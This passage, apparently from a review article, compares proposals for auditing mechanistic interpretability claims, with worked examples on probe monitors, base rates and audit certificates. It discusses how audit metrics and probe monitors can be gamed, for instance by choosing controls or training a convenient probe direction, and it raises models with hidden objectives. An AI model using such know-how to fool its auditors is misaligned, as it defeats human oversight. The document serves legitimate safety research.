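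Lan and colleagues' ten steps for auditing a patching study include rerunning part of it. Their example is an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors keep the model version fixed, confirm that the altered prompts are realistic and reproduce the main results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they recalculate with the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that had looked important have little effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the study's central claim.

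For example, suppose "urgent" and "non-urgent" both have a logit of 2, a third word has a logit of 3, and all other words have negligible probability. If a patch lowers the third word's logit to 1, the probabilities of "urgent" and "non-urgent" both rise from 21% to 42%, so the two words remain equally likely.

A further proposal would turn evidence about a circuit into a letter grade from A to E. Software would estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the circuit is to having no unnecessary parts, based on its size, whether it is sufficient, and how much performance falls when researchers remove each connection. Thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.60 would determine the grade. Lan and colleagues present this as an illustration and grade no real circuit with it. An A would mean only that the circuit is compact, though a customer or regulator might take it to mean much more. Lan and colleagues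 warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have refined it in practice.

### Five dimensions of an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose measuring every interpretability method in five ways.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
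| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them, and kept with only them |
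| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

Researchers would first define the behaviour and choose baselines, such as random directions or individual neurons. They would then report results on all five dimensions, including failures. Many of the measures are already in use, but Barez and colleagues don't report a trial of the whole procedure.

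The scores depend on choices that a developer could exploit. For example, Barez and colleagues calculate specificity as

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours

Suppose removing a head changes the target score by 3 points and each control score by 0.5. With two controls, specificity is 3/4, or 75%. With twelve controls, the same head scores 3/9, or 33%. An auditor would have to choose the controls, or at least fix the list before seeing the results.

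Barez and colleagues set no pass marks and acknowledge that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. They also expect the full evaluation to be expensive, especially the studies with people. Those studies may still be the most useful part for an audit. If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with it, they have learned something from the explanation. A persuasive but false explanation should improve their predictions less. But even a large improvement on ordinary inputs wouldn't show that people could predict a rare harmful answer.

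### Connecting a circuit to a safety property

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 ICML paper, sets eight requirements based on what regulators need to know, whereas most of the other proposals start from the experiment. Under these requirements, experts in the relevant field define the safety property, and technical auditors find and validate the circuits involved. The auditors' explanation must then be put into the experts' terms, with an estimate of how much it covers. If the developer corrects a fault, someone must verify that the correction lasts and check for side effects.

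The paper concludes that current methods fail two critical requirements, finding circuits automatically at scale and translating explanations faithfully into an expert's concepts with a measured level of coverage. The earlier example of the head that copied "40 mg" into a medical answer shows the second failure. Nobody could tell a doctor what share of the model's dosing decisions depends on that head, which a doctor would want to know. If the paper is right, no current explanation of a frontier system would meet all eight requirements.

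### A pilot with fixed thresholds

Seth and Sankarapu designed their voluntary pilot to start with what is already possible. A developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where X is something a verifier can check on its own test examples. The developer submits ordinary behavioural results and three kinds of internal evidence.

- **A probe** predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour. Its AUROC must be at least 0.95. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.)
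- **A patching result** identifies components that the behaviour depends on. For a claim about refusals, disabling them must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- **A before-and-after comparison** shows that the probe direction or circuit emerged during safety training. The change must be greater than zero.

The verifier or another independent body sets these floors in advance. The developer and verifier may agree to raise them but not lower them. The verifier then reruns the developer's code in a secure enclave, protected hardware that keeps the weights and training data sealed. A fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 chip, limits the cost and stops the verifier from searching indefinitely for a failure. The verifier publishes the outcome even if it can't reproduce the evidence.

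Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. At 405 billion parameters and above, running the model in an enclave adds prohibitive overhead, even for a probe. The before-and-after comparison also needs the model from before safety training, which developers may refuse to share for competitive reasons. The pilot is therefore least practical for the largest proprietary models. The May 2026 paper reports no trial of it.

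The floors are also weaker than they look. If the probe's scores for positive and negative examples follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only about half of the positives at a 1% false-positive rate. It would need an AUROC of about 0.998 to catch 95% of them at that rate. The floor for the before-and-after comparison is even weaker because any increase is enough to pass. A direction unrelated to safety training could pass about half the time by chance.

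Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could standardise weak evidence and make it look like a causal explanation. They reply that no single result would be decisive and that agreement among three results is more convincing. If the pilot fails to make the evidence reproducible, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims instead of accepting a poor substitute.

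Agreement between the three results helps only if they don't share an error. For example, if a model refuses because it reacts to certain words, a probe could detect those words, a patching experiment could find the heads that respond to them, and the response could have grown stronger during safety training. The results would agree without showing that the model recognises harmful intent. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that a developer could train a model to have a convenient probe direction or circuit that isn't important to how the model behaves in real use.

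### An invented submission

Suppose a company claims that its 70-billion-parameter model reliably refuses requests for detailed help with biological weapons in single-message English chats. The verifier prepares 1,000 such requests and 1,000 harmless biology questions.

The model refuses 98% of the dangerous requests. The company's probe has an AUROC of 0.998, and at the chosen threshold it flags 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless questions. Disabling 12 attention heads lowers the refusal rate from 98% to 40%. Since that rate normally varies between batches with a standard deviation of 2 points, the drop is 29 standard deviations. The company also shares the model from before safety training, on which the same probe direction has an AUROC of only 0.80. The verifier reproduces all of these results within the budget and publishes a pass.

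The company now wants to use the probe to monitor real conversations. Out of a million conversations, ten contain a dangerous request. On average, the probe catches 9.5 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, finding the nine or ten real ones takes more than 330 hours. A probe that barely met the AUROC floor might catch five, with the same number of false alarms.

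The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare dangerous requests are. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The verifier's test set is far too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the probe had flagged none of the 1,000 harmless questions, a true rate of 0.3% would still be plausible.

A second check could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, counting only the alarms that both raised would leave about nine real alarms and 100 false ones. But a virologist's legitimate questions would probably trigger both.

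### What the pass would support

An auditor could reasonably conclude from the behavioural test that this version of the model refused 98% of the verifier's dangerous requests. The internal evidence also shows that the model's activations distinguish the two sets of prompts and that the 12 heads contribute to its refusals on them. If those heads no longer contributed to refusals after an update, the company would know to repeat its refusal tests.

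The pass wouldn't support a claim that users can't get dangerous help, because the model failed to refuse 20 requests in the test and an attacker could try many more phrasings. It also wouldn't show that the model would still refuse in long conversations, in other languages or with access to tools. The verifier also hasn't established that the company's explanation is the only one that fits, and the uniqueness results give good reason to doubt that it is.

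The model version matters too. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and recorded mechanistic results with the saved version of the model and the type of intervention. When a study omitted such details, they kept only a narrower claim. They also want researchers to validate internal indicators before using them as safety metrics. An audit certificate could easily follow the same rules.

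Above all, the pass would not show that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu want mechanistic evidence for such claims, but their pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can check on test examples, and there are no such examples for an unknown objective. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

Researchers could make the pilot more informative by running it on both sound models and models with planted faults. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if the three kinds of evidence were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. That comparison would give auditors an error rate for all the evidence together, which a minimum standard for a single probe cannot provide.

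### Evidence required for each type of claim

| Audit claim | Lin and Liu | Lan and colleagues | Barez and colleagues | *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* | Seth and Sankarapu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations contain certain information | A clear statement that the claim is not causal | A follow-up intervention before any causal claim | Stability across seeds and samples; a search for confounding factors | No separate standard | Probe AUROC of at least 0.95 |
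| Certain components help to cause a behaviour | Numbered assumptions, each core one with a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation | Realistic altered prompts, a suitable metric and reproduced results | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity, compared with random components | A validated circuit | A reproduced effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations |
| A small circuit carries out a behaviour | The same, including the assumption that no other route matters | The ten-item checklist | All five dimensions | A validated circuit and a coverage estimate | No separate standard |
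| The model reliably does X in context C | The same disclosure if the claim is causal | No separate standard | No separate standard | An expert definition of X, validated circuits and a coverage estimate | Behavioural results and all three kinds of internal evidence |
| The model has no hidden objective | Disclosure, but no standard of proof | No separate standard | No separate standard | Circuit-finding at scale and measured coverage, which current methods can't provide | Outside the pilot |
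| **Trials so far** | Reviews of 10 and 30 existing papers | Checklist tried on one toy explanation; grades only illustrated | Individual measures in use; no reported trial of the whole procedure | Current methods fail two requirements | None reported in the May 2026 paper |
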